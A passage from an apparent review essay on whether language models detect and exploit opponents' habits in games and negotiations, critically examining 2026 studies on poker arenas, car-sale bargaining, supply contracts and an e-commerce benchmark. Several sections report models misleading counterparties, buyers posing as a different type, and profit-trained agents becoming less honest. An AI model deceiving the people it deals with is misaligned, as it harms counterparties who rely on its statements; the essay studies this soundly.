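A habit becomes visible only over many rounds, so a model that gives more weight to some rounds than others may get it wrong. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to recover each of the opponent's past moves from Llama's hidden state in round 15. The probes reached near-perfect accuracy on the first and most recent moves after about 20 passes through the training data, but took longer on moves from the middle of the game. In human memory, psychologists call this pattern the primacy and recency effects.

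Sobotka and colleagues warn that an adversary could exploit a model that remembers mainly the beginning and end of a game by cooperating early, defecting in the middle and cooperating again at the end. For example, if an opponent plays A in the first three and last three of 15 rounds and B in the other nine, it has played A 40 per cent of the time, but a player with this kind of memory would expect A. They did not test the models against such an adversary. They also measured how easily a probe recovers a move, and a move that is harder to recover may still count just as much in the model's decision.

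They found another problem in how the models revise their beliefs. Take again the two types that play A 28 and 63 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, in any round, an A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and a B should multiply the odds in favour of the first by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95. The researchers compared these factors with the changes in the decoded beliefs after each round. Llama's early revisions were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct revisions in the matrix games had fallen to less than half its initial value.

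Against an opponent that never changes, this does little harm, because the early rounds reveal most of what there is to know. It would do more harm against an opponent that stops trusting people after being cheated, because the model would be slow to notice the change. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same decline, but more slowly. But all of these opponents had fixed habits, so the experiments don't show how quickly a model would recover after a real change.

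The game's abstract presentation does not seem to explain the errors in belief. When the researchers described the matrix game as a series of meetings between the heads of two firms, the stated beliefs were still less accurate than the decoded ones, and the belief revisions still got worse over time.

### Poker with every card revealed

Poker players openly value the ability to profit from an opponent's habits. A sound player starts from a strategy close to equilibrium and departs from it when an opponent folds too often or bluffs too much. As in bargaining, hidden information makes habits hard to read, since players usually don't show their cards when a hand ends early.

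*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed this difficulty. It describes a platform on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, where language models compete in chess, poker and the social deduction game Werewolf. The poker game is two-player Texas hold'em with no betting limit. Each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five shared ones, betting as the shared cards appear. After every hand, both models see each other's private cards, even if one of them folded. The models play episodes of 100 hands, and at each decision a model receives the full text of all earlier hands in the episode. Its instructions are to play close to equilibrium by default and to deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies.

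These choices make exploitation about as easy as it could be. The model doesn't have to remember anything, can see what the opponent held each time the opponent bet or folded, and is explicitly allowed to use what it finds. Both players also start each hand with the same number of chips, so a change in style late in an episode can't be due to one of them running low on chips.

To reduce the influence of luck, the models played each sequence of deals twice, swapping cards and seats the second time. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000 across the ten models. The table shows each model's average winnings, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets), and how often it folded from the big blind when the opponent opened with a raise.

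| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Folds to an opening raise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 7.6% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 21.9% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 20.8% |

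Some models were evidently much better at poker than others. But their winnings are averages over whole episodes, so they don't show whether a model's play against a given opponent improved as the record of hands grew. A model could win as much by playing the same way in the first hand as in the hundredth. Mirrored deals cancel out differences in cards, but they don't separate general skill from adaptation.

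When its opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 raised again 56.7 per cent of the time, by far the highest rate. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say this worked mainly because it exploited weaker opponents. Grok won 90 per cent of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It may have noticed which opponents gave way under pressure, or it may have been aggressive with everybody and earned a lot from those who handled it badly.

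The opponents had habits that a model could exploit. For example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folds far more often than GPT-5.2. Suppose a two-player game has compulsory bets of 1 and 2 chips, and the model that has made the smaller bet raises to 4 with a worthless hand, adding 3 chips to a pot of 3. If it bet no more and lost those chips every time the opponent stayed in, it would lose an average of 2.54 chips against GPT-5.2 but only 0.37 against Gemini. Since even poor cards sometimes win, a model should raise with many more bad hands against Gemini than against GPT-5.2.

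An episode is long enough for a model to discover this. It holds the smaller position in about 50 of the 100 hands. If it raised in 45 of them, Gemini would fold to about 20 of those raises and GPT-5.2 to three or four. A researcher could compare how often each model raised with weak cards against these two opponents in the first 20 hands and in the last 20. If the difference between the opponents grew during the episode, the model would have adapted to them. Comparing its winnings over the same hands would show whether adapting increased them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report each model's raising and folding rates only as averages across all opponents, but they have published the hand records, so others could make the comparison.

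An even clearer test would hide the earlier hands in half of the episodes, as Murgoci, Spaan and Oren did with their poker program.

### Scores for reading opponents

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tries to measure opponent reading directly. Seven models played at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands each. They knew their opponents only as "Player 1", "Player 2" and so on, and each player kept the same label throughout. After every hand, each model could rewrite a private notebook of up to 16,000 characters, with instructions to record opponents' tendencies and ways to exploit them.

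The program also gave each model running statistics on how often each opponent put money in voluntarily, how often it raised before the shared cards appeared, and the ratio of its bets and raises to its calls. This did part of the observing for the models, but they still had to decide what the numbers meant for their own play.

Half of a model's opponent-reading score depends on how differently it acts when different opponents are still in the hand. The researchers count how often the model folds, checks, calls, bets, raises or goes all-in while each opponent is present, then calculate how far apart these distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The other half comes from a panel of three language models that grade up to 50 samples of the model's written reasoning. A sample gets no points if it mentions no opponent, one if it mentions an opponent only in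 general terms, and two if it names an opponent's specific tendency and adjusts to it.

Neither half checks whether a read is correct. The graders see the stage of the hand, the action and the reasoning, but not the opponent's record. If a model writes that Player 4 folds to large raises and that it will therefore raise, it can get two points even if Player 4 has never folded. In the behavioural half, players can appear to adapt to an opponent without knowing its habits. A player that stays in only with excellent cards will usually bet more, and others will fold more often when it is present, even if they look only at the size of the bet. With as few as 20 actions per opponent, chance alone will also produce some difference in behaviour.

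Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.46 out of 1, and won $3,705 in game money over the 50 sessions, second to Claude Opus 4.6's $15,730. This doesn't show that reading opponents is unprofitable, because winnings also depend on other poker skills. To find out what a read was worth, the researchers would have to trace particular reads to the hands in which the model used them.

Singla and colleagues examine a few selected poker hands. In one, Grok had classed DeepSeek V3.1 as a "nit", a player who takes few risks, and wrote that nits fold to repeated aggression. Grok's ace and eight made no pair with the shared cards, but it bet, and bet again after DeepSeek called. DeepSeek folded a king and a jack, and Grok won a pot of $260. A read, an adjustment and a gain occur together in this hand, but one hand can't show how often DeepSeek would have folded in such a situation, or whether Grok would have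 made the same bluff against someone else.

In another hand, Claude had a note that Player 4 (Grok) folds to heavy re-raises. Claude re-raised to $700 with an ace and a queen, and Grok folded as predicted. Claude said it had relied on the note. But GPT-5.4 then went all-in and Claude won that pot too, so the size of its win depended partly on a player the note wasn't about. Singla and colleagues say that Claude had built up the note over earlier sessions, but they also say that every session of the main tournament began with an empty notebook. If the notebook did start empty, Claude can only have learned Grok's habit from the 16 earlier hands of that session.

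The study's adaptability score doesn't establish whether models read their opponents either. Half of it rewards a model if the gap between its investments and its winnings shrinks over successive groups of five hands. The other half rewards changes in style between groups and between sessions. But the compulsory bets also rise every five hands, from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100 by the end. Any sensible player changes its style as the stakes grow, so a model could score well without responding to its opponents. All seven models' scores were within 0.024 of each other.

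Some of the descriptive figures are also unreliable. Singla and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro voluntarily entered 14.8 per cent of pots overall, but at least 26 per cent from every seat at the table. These figures can't both be right, because the overall rate is an average across the seats and can't be lower than the lowest of them.

### Does a notebook from earlier games help?

Singla and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on memory, which comes closest to testing whether models use what they learned about an opponent's weakness in a later game. Three models played ten sessions of ten hands with a summary from an earlier tournament in their notebooks, and ten sessions with the same deals but empty notebooks. The table shows average winnings per session in game dollars, using the study's labels A and B for the two conditions.

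| Model | Condition A | Condition B | A minus B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.099 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that memory helped GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi K2. In their discussion, they describe A as the condition with the summary, but their list of results by session labels A as the condition without memory, which would reverse both conclusions. It is therefore uncertain which model memory helped and which it hurt.

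Whether the effect exists is also uncertain. None of the differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the experiment was too small to detect even fairly large effects reliably. GPT-5.4's difference between the two conditions had a standard deviation of about $210 across sessions. With that much variation, the researchers would have needed about 30 pairs of sessions, rather than ten, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of $115.

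A larger experiment would still have to test which part of the notebook was useful. The models had instructions to record both profiles of their opponents and general lessons about strategy, and a model could benefit from the lessons without remembering anything about a particular player. The name swap described in the previous section would separate the two effects, because it would make the profiles misleading but leave the general lessons intact.

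## Does knowing the other side help a language model within one negotiation?

A model playing poker has to work out its opponent's habits before it can use them, but in a negotiation an experimenter can simply tell the model what the other side wants. If the model gets no better deal with this correct information, it would probably not benefit from working out the same facts itself.

### Telling one side what the other wants

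In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with car sales. Two agents, both using Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiated over ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, model, colour, interior, warranty, service, accessories and the trade-in value of the buyer's old car. For each trial, the researchers randomised how much each side cared about each term. They scored the final contract for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that side's ideal).

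An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible ones, without exact weights. Its instructions were to exploit the list by using the other side's critical items as leverage, making no concession without getting something in return, and offering just enough for the other side to accept. The instructions also stressed that reaching a deal was important, and late in the negotiation they told both agents to accept anything better than walking away.

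The researchers ran 100 trials in each condition. The table shows average utilities over the completed deals.

| Who received the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors from zero, but the seller's loss is only 1.7, so the loss could be due to chance.

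The result changes if failed negotiations count as zero for both sides. Giving the seller the list then barely changes the buyer's average (0.57 without it, 0.56 with it) but lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31, a drop of about 2.4 standard errors. The exact sizes are uncertain because the failure rate was unstable. When Cosentino and colleagues reran the condition without lists for a second experiment, only 5 per cent of negotiations failed.

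A replication with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoids this problem, since about a tenth of its negotiations failed whether or not the seller had the list. When only the seller had it, the buyer again gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. When only the buyer was informed, the buyer lost 0.013 and the seller gained 0.037. None of the losses is large, but neither model gained much from its own information in any of these one-sided conditions, despite instructions to exploit it.

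### From belief to offer

The informed agents took in the information on the list. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read each agent's private reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed agents' accuracy exceeded roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. This isn't strong evidence of inference, because an informed agent only had to repeat its instructions. The uninformed agents, which had only the conversation to go on, also did better than chance.

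Some of the reasoning contained a sensible plan. Before the first offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service but cared little about the trade-in value and the down payment, so the buyer could push on those.

To see how agents used these beliefs, the researchers scored each revised offer in two ways. Concession is the total distance the offer moved in the directions the agent believed the other side wanted, ignoring moves the opposite way. Own gain is the average movement on the agent's top priorities, counted as positive when it favours the agent. Both measure movement as a fraction of the range the agent is allowed to offer.

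Suppose a seller's two top priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value, and it believes the buyer wants a smaller down payment. It lowers the down payment from 30 to 25 per cent. The permitted range runs from 15 to 40 per cent, so the concession is 5/25, or 0.2. If the seller changes nothing else, its own gain is zero. If in return it raises the price by a tenth of its $30,000 range, from $40,000 to $43,000, its gain averaged over its two priorities is (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05.

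The agents rarely made such exchanges. When they conceded something, their own gain was typically near zero or negative, and when only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted. DeepSeek buyers were also accommodating, but Qwen buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. An accommodating seller that knows what the buyer wants may just offer it.

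Own gain is a harsh measure of bargaining skill, though, because even good negotiators usually open with an ambitious offer and then come down, which often gives them a negative own gain. When a seller lowers its price, the change counts as both a concession and a loss, and the measure leaves out anything the buyer concedes in return in the next offer. The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers that gave in on the model or the interior did not get a better price in return. Their prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those in deals where the buyer gave in.

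This resembles the belief-action gap in the matrix games, but acting on that knowledge was harder in the car sales. No single move is the best response to a list of preferences, so the agent has to plan a series of exchanges and predict how the other side will react to each.

### The first price and the missing exchange

Cosentino and colleagues found that in 123 negotiations over sedans, the first price that either side proposed predicted the final price much better than how much the buyer or the seller cared about price. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that all the models they tested were prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. Cosentino and colleagues did not assign opening prices at random, so an agent's habits may have shaped both its first price and its later ones. If the opening price does influence the final one, a negotiator could exploit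 this against almost any model by opening ambitiously, without learning anything about that particular opponent.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried to improve how the agents bargained. Before each offer, both agents had to fill in a template that named one feature to concede, one to demand in return and the package that combined them. When each side was also given the other's preferences, the template raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent. The buyer's utility fell from 0.725 to 0.696 and the seller's rose from 0.440 to 0.463, changes too small to distinguish from chance. The template also did not make the deals more efficient, meaning that it did not reduce the number of changes that would help one side without hurting the other.

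For example, one buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a trade-in value of $7,000, and the seller replied by offering accessories in return for a trade-in value of $5,000. Each package made sense alone, but the seller's reply lowered the trade-in value the buyer had asked for and ignored the down payment it had offered. Because both agents used the template, the experiment can't show whether it would have helped one agent against an opponent without it.

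The preference lists did improve efficiency. When both sides had one, the average distance from an efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053. So the models could use information about each other to find better joint deals, though neither side could reliably use it to its own advantage.

These results cover only the last two of the five steps, acting and gaining, and only one kind of knowledge. The agents received their opponents' preferences instead of inferring them from earlier play, and a buyer's preference for a sedan is not a weakness like credulity. An agent might find it easier to exploit an opponent if told that it always gives in after the third refusal than if given a list of its ten preferences.

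### Knowing the other side's limit

The most a buyer will pay, or the least a seller will accept, is simpler to use. A seller that knows a buyer will pay up to $2 for a bag of rice can ask for $1.95 and refuse to go lower. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether models do this.

Their agents bargained over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and bread, for at most six rounds. In each round, the buyer and the seller sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The trade divided the surplus, which is the difference between the two sides' limits, between the buyer and the seller. An informed agent knew the other side's exact limit, and an uninformed one knew only the range the researchers had drawn it from. Unlike the car sellers, the informed agents had no instructions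 on how to use what they knew.

Each of the five models bargained against itself, with 80 trials per condition. The table shows the share of the surplus that each role obtained when neither side knew the other's limit and when only that role knew it.

| Model | Seller, neither informed | Seller, only seller informed | Buyer, neither informed | Buyer, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
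| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

Every model did worse in both roles when it knew more than its opponent. Failed deals can't explain this, since at least 97.5 per cent of negotiations succeeded in every condition.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side concedes towards an ambitious offer from the uninformed side. A negotiation over a loaf of bread shows how ignorance might help. The buyer could pay at most $2.64 and the seller could accept no less than $1.32, but neither knew the other's limit. The seller, played by Claude Opus 4.7, opened at $3.20 and came down slowly. They settled at $2.30, which gave the seller about three-quarters of the surplus. A seller that knew the buyer's limit might have opened at $2.64 or less, and would then have had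 less to concede before reaching the middle.

If this explanation is right, the models do use information about the opponent, but mainly to judge which offers are realistic. A shrewd seller would keep that information secret and still open at $3.20.

### Credulous words, tough offers

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also looked for credulity, the weakness central to this question. They had GPT-5.2 read the conversations and both sides' true limits, then rate honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means outright lying, 1 means misleading without technically lying, and 2 means withholding unfavourable facts. For credulity, 2 means that an agent questions claims it can't check, and 3 means that it tends to trust them.

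When only one side was informed, its average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models, so it usually misled the other side. In the bread negotiation, where neither side was informed, the seller said it couldn't go below $2.30, almost a dollar above its real limit. When only one side was informed, the other was slightly trusting, with credulity between 2.25 and 2.69. When neither was informed, nearly all credulity scores were below 2.

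The trusting side got the larger share of the surplus, so it can't have lost much by trusting, although the models do seem to have a weakness that a liar could use. An agent can leave a claim unchallenged and still refuse to change its price. Credulity here means acting on a claim, and judging by the prices, the agents seem to have seldom done so.

The scores may also be unreliable. The judge rated an uninformed agent as more trusting when its opponent was informed, even though the agent's instructions were almost the same in both cases. The informed opponent's messages may have been more convincing, but the judge also knew which side had the information, which may have influenced its ratings.

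*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses payoffs instead of words to identify models' weaknesses. It tests the models in auctions, markets and public goods games, in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a common fund. Researchers can calculate the exact Nash equilibria of these games and compare them with the models' results, including those against rational and adversarial opponents. According to the paper, the models conceded too much, were vulnerable to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

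An opponent designed to exploit such flaws can therefore find something to exploit, but another language model might not. An exploitable move also isn't always a mistake. Like B's trust in the game with the five tokens, a contribution to the common fund can benefit the player who makes it if the others reciprocate.

### Training for profit

The untrained models in the bargaining study seldom profited from information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible. The model attempted each scenario 16 times, and the training algorithm ranked the attempts by the agent's profit and favoured the better ones. The reward did not account for honesty. They used two versions of the algorithm, GRPO and CISPO, and in separate runs trained only the buyer, only the seller, or one model that played both roles.

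Training a buyer while it knew the seller's limit seems to have made it better at bargaining but less honest. The buyer lowered the average price by about 45 per cent of the surplus with either version, and its share rose by 34 to 37 percentage points. Its honesty score fell by about 0.35.

Training the seller had a stronger effect. Sellers that knew the buyer's limit raised prices by 35 per cent of the surplus when trained with GRPO and 47 per cent when trained with CISPO, and their honesty fell by 0.44 and 0.72 respectively. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The untrained buyer became 0.46 points more trusting in its replies to the GRPO seller, but not to the CISPO seller.

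The trained sellers pushed prices up by similar amounts whether or not they knew the buyer's limit. Knowing the limit made the difference to their profit:

| Change in the seller's share of the surplus | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides know the other's limit | +37 points | +30 points |
| Only the seller knows | +31 points | +18 points |
| Only the buyer knows | −6 points | −4 points |
| Neither side knows | −10 points | −28 points |

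The seller must have lost many deals when it didn't know the limit, because its share fell even though it charged more in the deals it made. The trained seller may have used its knowledge to choose demands that the buyer would barely accept. Or uninformed sellers may have had less to gain from training because they already did well without it.

Either way, a disadvantage became an advantage after training. The results do not show that the model learned to recognise a weak opponent, because it faced the same untrained Qwen3-8B in both training and testing. It could have learned this opponent's flaws or just become tougher with everybody.

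When one model trained in both roles against itself, the outcome favoured sellers and reduced the two sides' combined surplus. The prices did more harm than the words. In one negotiation over salt, the trained agents exchanged the same bland remarks about fair prices as the untrained ones, but the seller asked for $7 and the buyer agreed to $6.50, although its limit was $6.17. The judge gave the trained seller 0 for honesty and the untrained one 2. If the rest of the conversation was as bland as its opening, the honesty score partly measures how much the seller demands, and some of the decline in honesty after training may reflect higher demands.

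### Buyers that disguise what they need

The best evidence that models reason about what an opponent believes comes from a larger study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts. The buyer knew whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40, but the seller knew only that both were equally likely. They had to agree on an order quantity and a total payment.

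A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it. High demand means there is more profit to divide, so a seller that knows about it can ask for more. The buyer may get better terms by pretending its demand is low, but it then has to accept a smaller order. A buyer whose demand really is low wants the seller to know that.

Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the buyers' messages and private reasoning and classify each turn. Low-demand buyers tried to convey their true type in 65 per cent of turns on average, compared with 22 per cent for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers posed as the other type in 13.8 per cent of turns, compared with 1.3 per cent for low-demand buyers, so the models could evidently tell when being mistaken for the other type would help them. Averaged over both kinds of buyer, posing was also more common in the most capable models, at 11.1 per cent,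 than in the weakest, at 4.5 per cent.

The buyers were less good at judging when posing helps most. According to the theory that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark, a high-demand buyer should pose more often when it loses more from delay, because a seller that knows the buyer's type can then extract more. Instead, the buyers posed in only 9.2 per cent of turns when delay hurt them most, compared with 17.8 per cent when neither side was in a hurry. All of these figures depend on the classifier, which the researchers caution is only approximate.

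The sellers did little to find out which type of buyer they faced. In the theoretical solution, a seller that moves first proposes a contract that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer rejects, so the response reveals the buyer's type. The models' sellers instead opened with an average quantity of 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two types. A seller that opens this way has to learn the buyer's demand from what the buyer says or offers next.

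In another part of the study, both agents knew how much each would lose from delay, so each could see if the other was impatient. When the buyer was patient and the seller was not, the buyer got 71 per cent of the surplus. When the buyer was the impatient one, it got 40 per cent. The patient side did better, but the buyer's share changed by only 31 percentage points, compared with 78 in the theoretical solution. The patient side may have exploited the other's impatience by holding out. But an impatient agent that considers only its own losses would also settle early, and the patient side would then gain without using its knowledge. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to hide the impatience from the other side in half of the negotiations.

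When models from different companies negotiated with each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the largest shares, 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. Liang and Xu found that it explicitly considered both sides' patience and claimed between 82 and 92 per cent of the surplus in its first offer. Its success could come from understanding its opponents or from making ambitious first offers to all of them.

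### Do better estimates produce better deals?

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a separate program for estimating the other parties' preferences. The experiments used the six-party building negotiation described earlier, with GPT-4.1 as every agent. Only three of the 720 possible deals satisfied all six parties, so knowing what the others wanted was a large advantage in finding one.

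The program keeps a list of possible preference profiles for each party and updates their probabilities after every message. Suppose hiring local workers accounts for 60 per cent of what the union cares about in one profile and 20 per cent in another. If the union says that local hiring matters to it, the program triples the odds of the first profile relative to the second (0.6/0.2 = 3). The program also assumes that each party demands a lot at first and gradually less, and gives more weight to profiles under which the party's actual offers fit that pattern.

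Konishi and colleagues compared this program with one that used only the offers and with GPT-4.1's direct estimates. In one set of 500 games per method, only the leader of the negotiation received estimates, and in another all six parties did. Without estimates, all six agreed in 37 per cent of games.

| Source of the estimates | Average squared error | All six agree, leader estimates | All six agree, everyone estimates |
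|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and offers | 159 | 46% | 62% |
| Offers only | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1's direct estimates | 163 | 40% | 32% |

Explicit estimates can help a group agree, but their accuracy doesn't explain why some helped more than others. GPT-4.1's own estimates were almost as accurate as the program's, yet they helped little when only the leader had them and seemed to do harm when everyone did. The offers-only program was the least accurate, but it did nearly as well as the best one when only the leader used it. Perhaps the programs' estimates changed more consistently from round to round, which would make them easier to act on than a fresh guess each time.

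The most accurate estimates hardly raised the leader's own chance of getting an acceptable deal. A deal was valid if at least five parties accepted it, including the two with a veto. The leader was one of those two, so every valid deal met its minimum. The share of games with a valid deal was 76 per cent without estimates, 78 per cent when the leader used the combined program, which gave the most accurate estimates, and 82 per cent when it used the offers-only one. The main beneficiary was the sixth party, which the leader could otherwise have left out. The leader may still have gained in other ways, since these rates don't measure how far above its minimum it finished.

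The program also treats the parties' stated preferences as true, so a union could exploit it by exaggerating how much it cares about local hiring. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving a party's statements less weight when its offers contradict them.

Agents built entirely around such calculations can earn more for themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) used multiplayer bargaining games to compare 216 people, several leading language models and custom Bayesian agents, which update probabilities as Konishi and colleagues' program does. The Bayesian agents obtained the highest surplus. They also made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, while the language models were more conservative, so the Bayesian agents' advantage may have come from bargaining more aggressively rather than from better estimates. A researcher could test this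 by giving a language model the Bayesian agent's estimates and checking whether the model's payoff rises.

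## Do language models bargain better against the same opponent over repeated negotiations?

An agent that bargains with the same opponent many times can see, without outside help, which offers the opponent accepted, how soon it conceded and what each tactic earned. Liu and colleagues tested whether language models improve with this experience, then built a method to help them do so. Their agents receive the record of all earlier negotiations, so the experiments test whether agents can observe an opponent, draw inferences, act on them and gain from doing so, but not whether they can remember past negotiations themselves.

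### Two games without a single best strategy

In the buyer-seller game, an item costs the seller 43 to produce and the buyer has a budget of 63. Neither knows the other's limit. They alternate turns, normally up to ten in total. Each turn combines a formal move, such as a price or an acceptance, with a free-text message. If they agree, the price divides the surplus of 20 between them. Otherwise, both earn nothing.

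The resource exchange game leaves more room for cooperation. One agent holds 25 units of a resource that it values at 0.5 each and 5 units of another that it values at 2.5 each. For the other agent, the two resources are swapped. If each agent gives away its 25 units of the resource it values less, both gain 50 in value.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a single negotiation of either kind, no strategy is best against every opponent. If a seller picks its opening message from 1,000 possibilities, any strategy it uses must give at least one of them a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. A buyer could accept any price up to 63 if the seller opens with that message, and otherwise break off the talks. Against this buyer, the strategy earns at most 0.02 on average, while a seller that knew the buyer's rule would earn 20. Free text allows far more than 1,000 messages, so a strategy can miss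 almost everything it could have earned.

A buyer that responds only to a password is hardly realistic, and experience would help little against it because each failure rules out only one message. Ordinary differences between buyers also affect how much a seller earns. If one buyer accepts any price up to 63 and another walks away from any price above 53, a seller that asks for 63 earns 20 from the first and nothing from the second, while asking for 53 earns 10 from each. One or two negotiations could reveal which buyer the seller is facing.

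The researchers also compared seven personas in the buyer-seller game. Five prompts told agents to be cunning and insulting, desperate, purely rational, fair-minded or emotional. Another told them to respond in kind to their opponent, and the last told them to list five strategies before choosing one. No persona was consistently best across pairings, not even the cunning and desperate ones that Bianchi and colleagues had found effective. A negotiator could therefore gain by matching its style to its opponent, though some of the variation between pairings may be chance.

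### Twenty negotiations with the same opponent

Liu and colleagues had two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents play the buyer-seller game 20 times in a row, with access to the history. For each of the 49 pairings of personas, they compared one agent's average reward in the first five negotiations with its average in the last five. Performance mostly stagnated, and they concluded that language models may fail to adapt even when asked to.

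But both agents had the history and could have learned from it. If the seller learns that the buyer gives in after the third refusal, and the buyer learns that the seller always comes down from its opening price, their advantages may cancel out. A correlation between early and late rewards also doesn't measure improvement. Suppose an agent earns 4, 8 and 12 in three pairings early on, and 7, 11 and 15 in the same pairings later. The correlation is perfect, yet the agent has improved by 3 in every pairing. The average change in reward would be more informative, ideally against an opponent that can't learn.

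In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), Fu, Khot and colleagues had models haggle over a balloon, with the seller always opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. The researchers cleared the memory of the opponent, GPT-3.5 Turbo, after every round. The other player kept its past dialogues and also received three suggestions from a critic, a second copy of that player's model that had read those dialogues.

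Models playing the seller got higher prices after feedback. Across 500 games, the average price rose from $16.26 to $17.03 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from $15.40 to $16.98 for Claude 1.3. As a buyer, GPT-4 paid $3 less on average after one round of feedback and kept improving over five rounds. But sellers that insisted on higher prices closed fewer deals, which can reduce their total profit. For example, a seller that makes $7 per deal on 95 deals earns $665, while one that makes $8 per deal on 80 deals earns $640.

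The player probably learned more from the critic about bargaining in general than about this opponent's habits. When Fu and colleagues replaced the critic's advice with three tips chosen at random from ten they had written, prices rose about as much, to $16.83 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16.89 for Claude 1.3. The tips couldn't refer to anything the opponent had just done, although the player may still have learned something from the dialogue. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried a similar procedure for their bargaining study but found it too expensive to use on a large scale.

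### Suppliers that never change their limits

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, against scripted opponents. In each of five runs, a model ran online shops for a simulated year and bargained with suppliers for its stock. A program made all the suppliers' pricing decisions, and a language model only put them into words. Each honest supplier had a fixed minimum price for each item, so a model could sensibly open its next negotiation by offering the lowest price it had already paid. The supplier had accepted that price before and might go lower.

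The models made 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Fan and colleagues compared each price with the lowest the model had previously paid that supplier for that item, and averaged the overpayment. They divided this by the average overpayment after shuffling the same prices. A ratio of 1 means the order of a model's prices looks random, and a higher ratio means it tended to get its best prices early.

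Only two models scored below 1, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview at 0.83 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.92. The median was 1.37. Fifteen models did worse than the shuffled prices by more than two standard deviations, and only the Qwen model did better by that margin. Alibaba's Qwen team developed both that model and the benchmark.

So most models failed to use even a simple fact about an opponent that stayed the same all year. They may have forgotten it, because the program deleted the oldest parts of a model's transcript once it reached 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words). To keep old prices, a model had to save them in its notes, and the models devoted only 2.1 per cent of their actions to those notes. Models with growing businesses may also have chosen to haggle less, because each message to suppliers took half an hour of a ten-hour working day.

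The models also returned to suppliers that cheated them by overcharging, delivering too little or sending defective goods. Of 1,141 agreements with these suppliers, 943 were for items that the model had negotiated with the same supplier at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, these suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early in the year. But the environment never identified the supplier of a bad batch, so some of the cheating was hard to trace.

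### Simulating the opponent before each move

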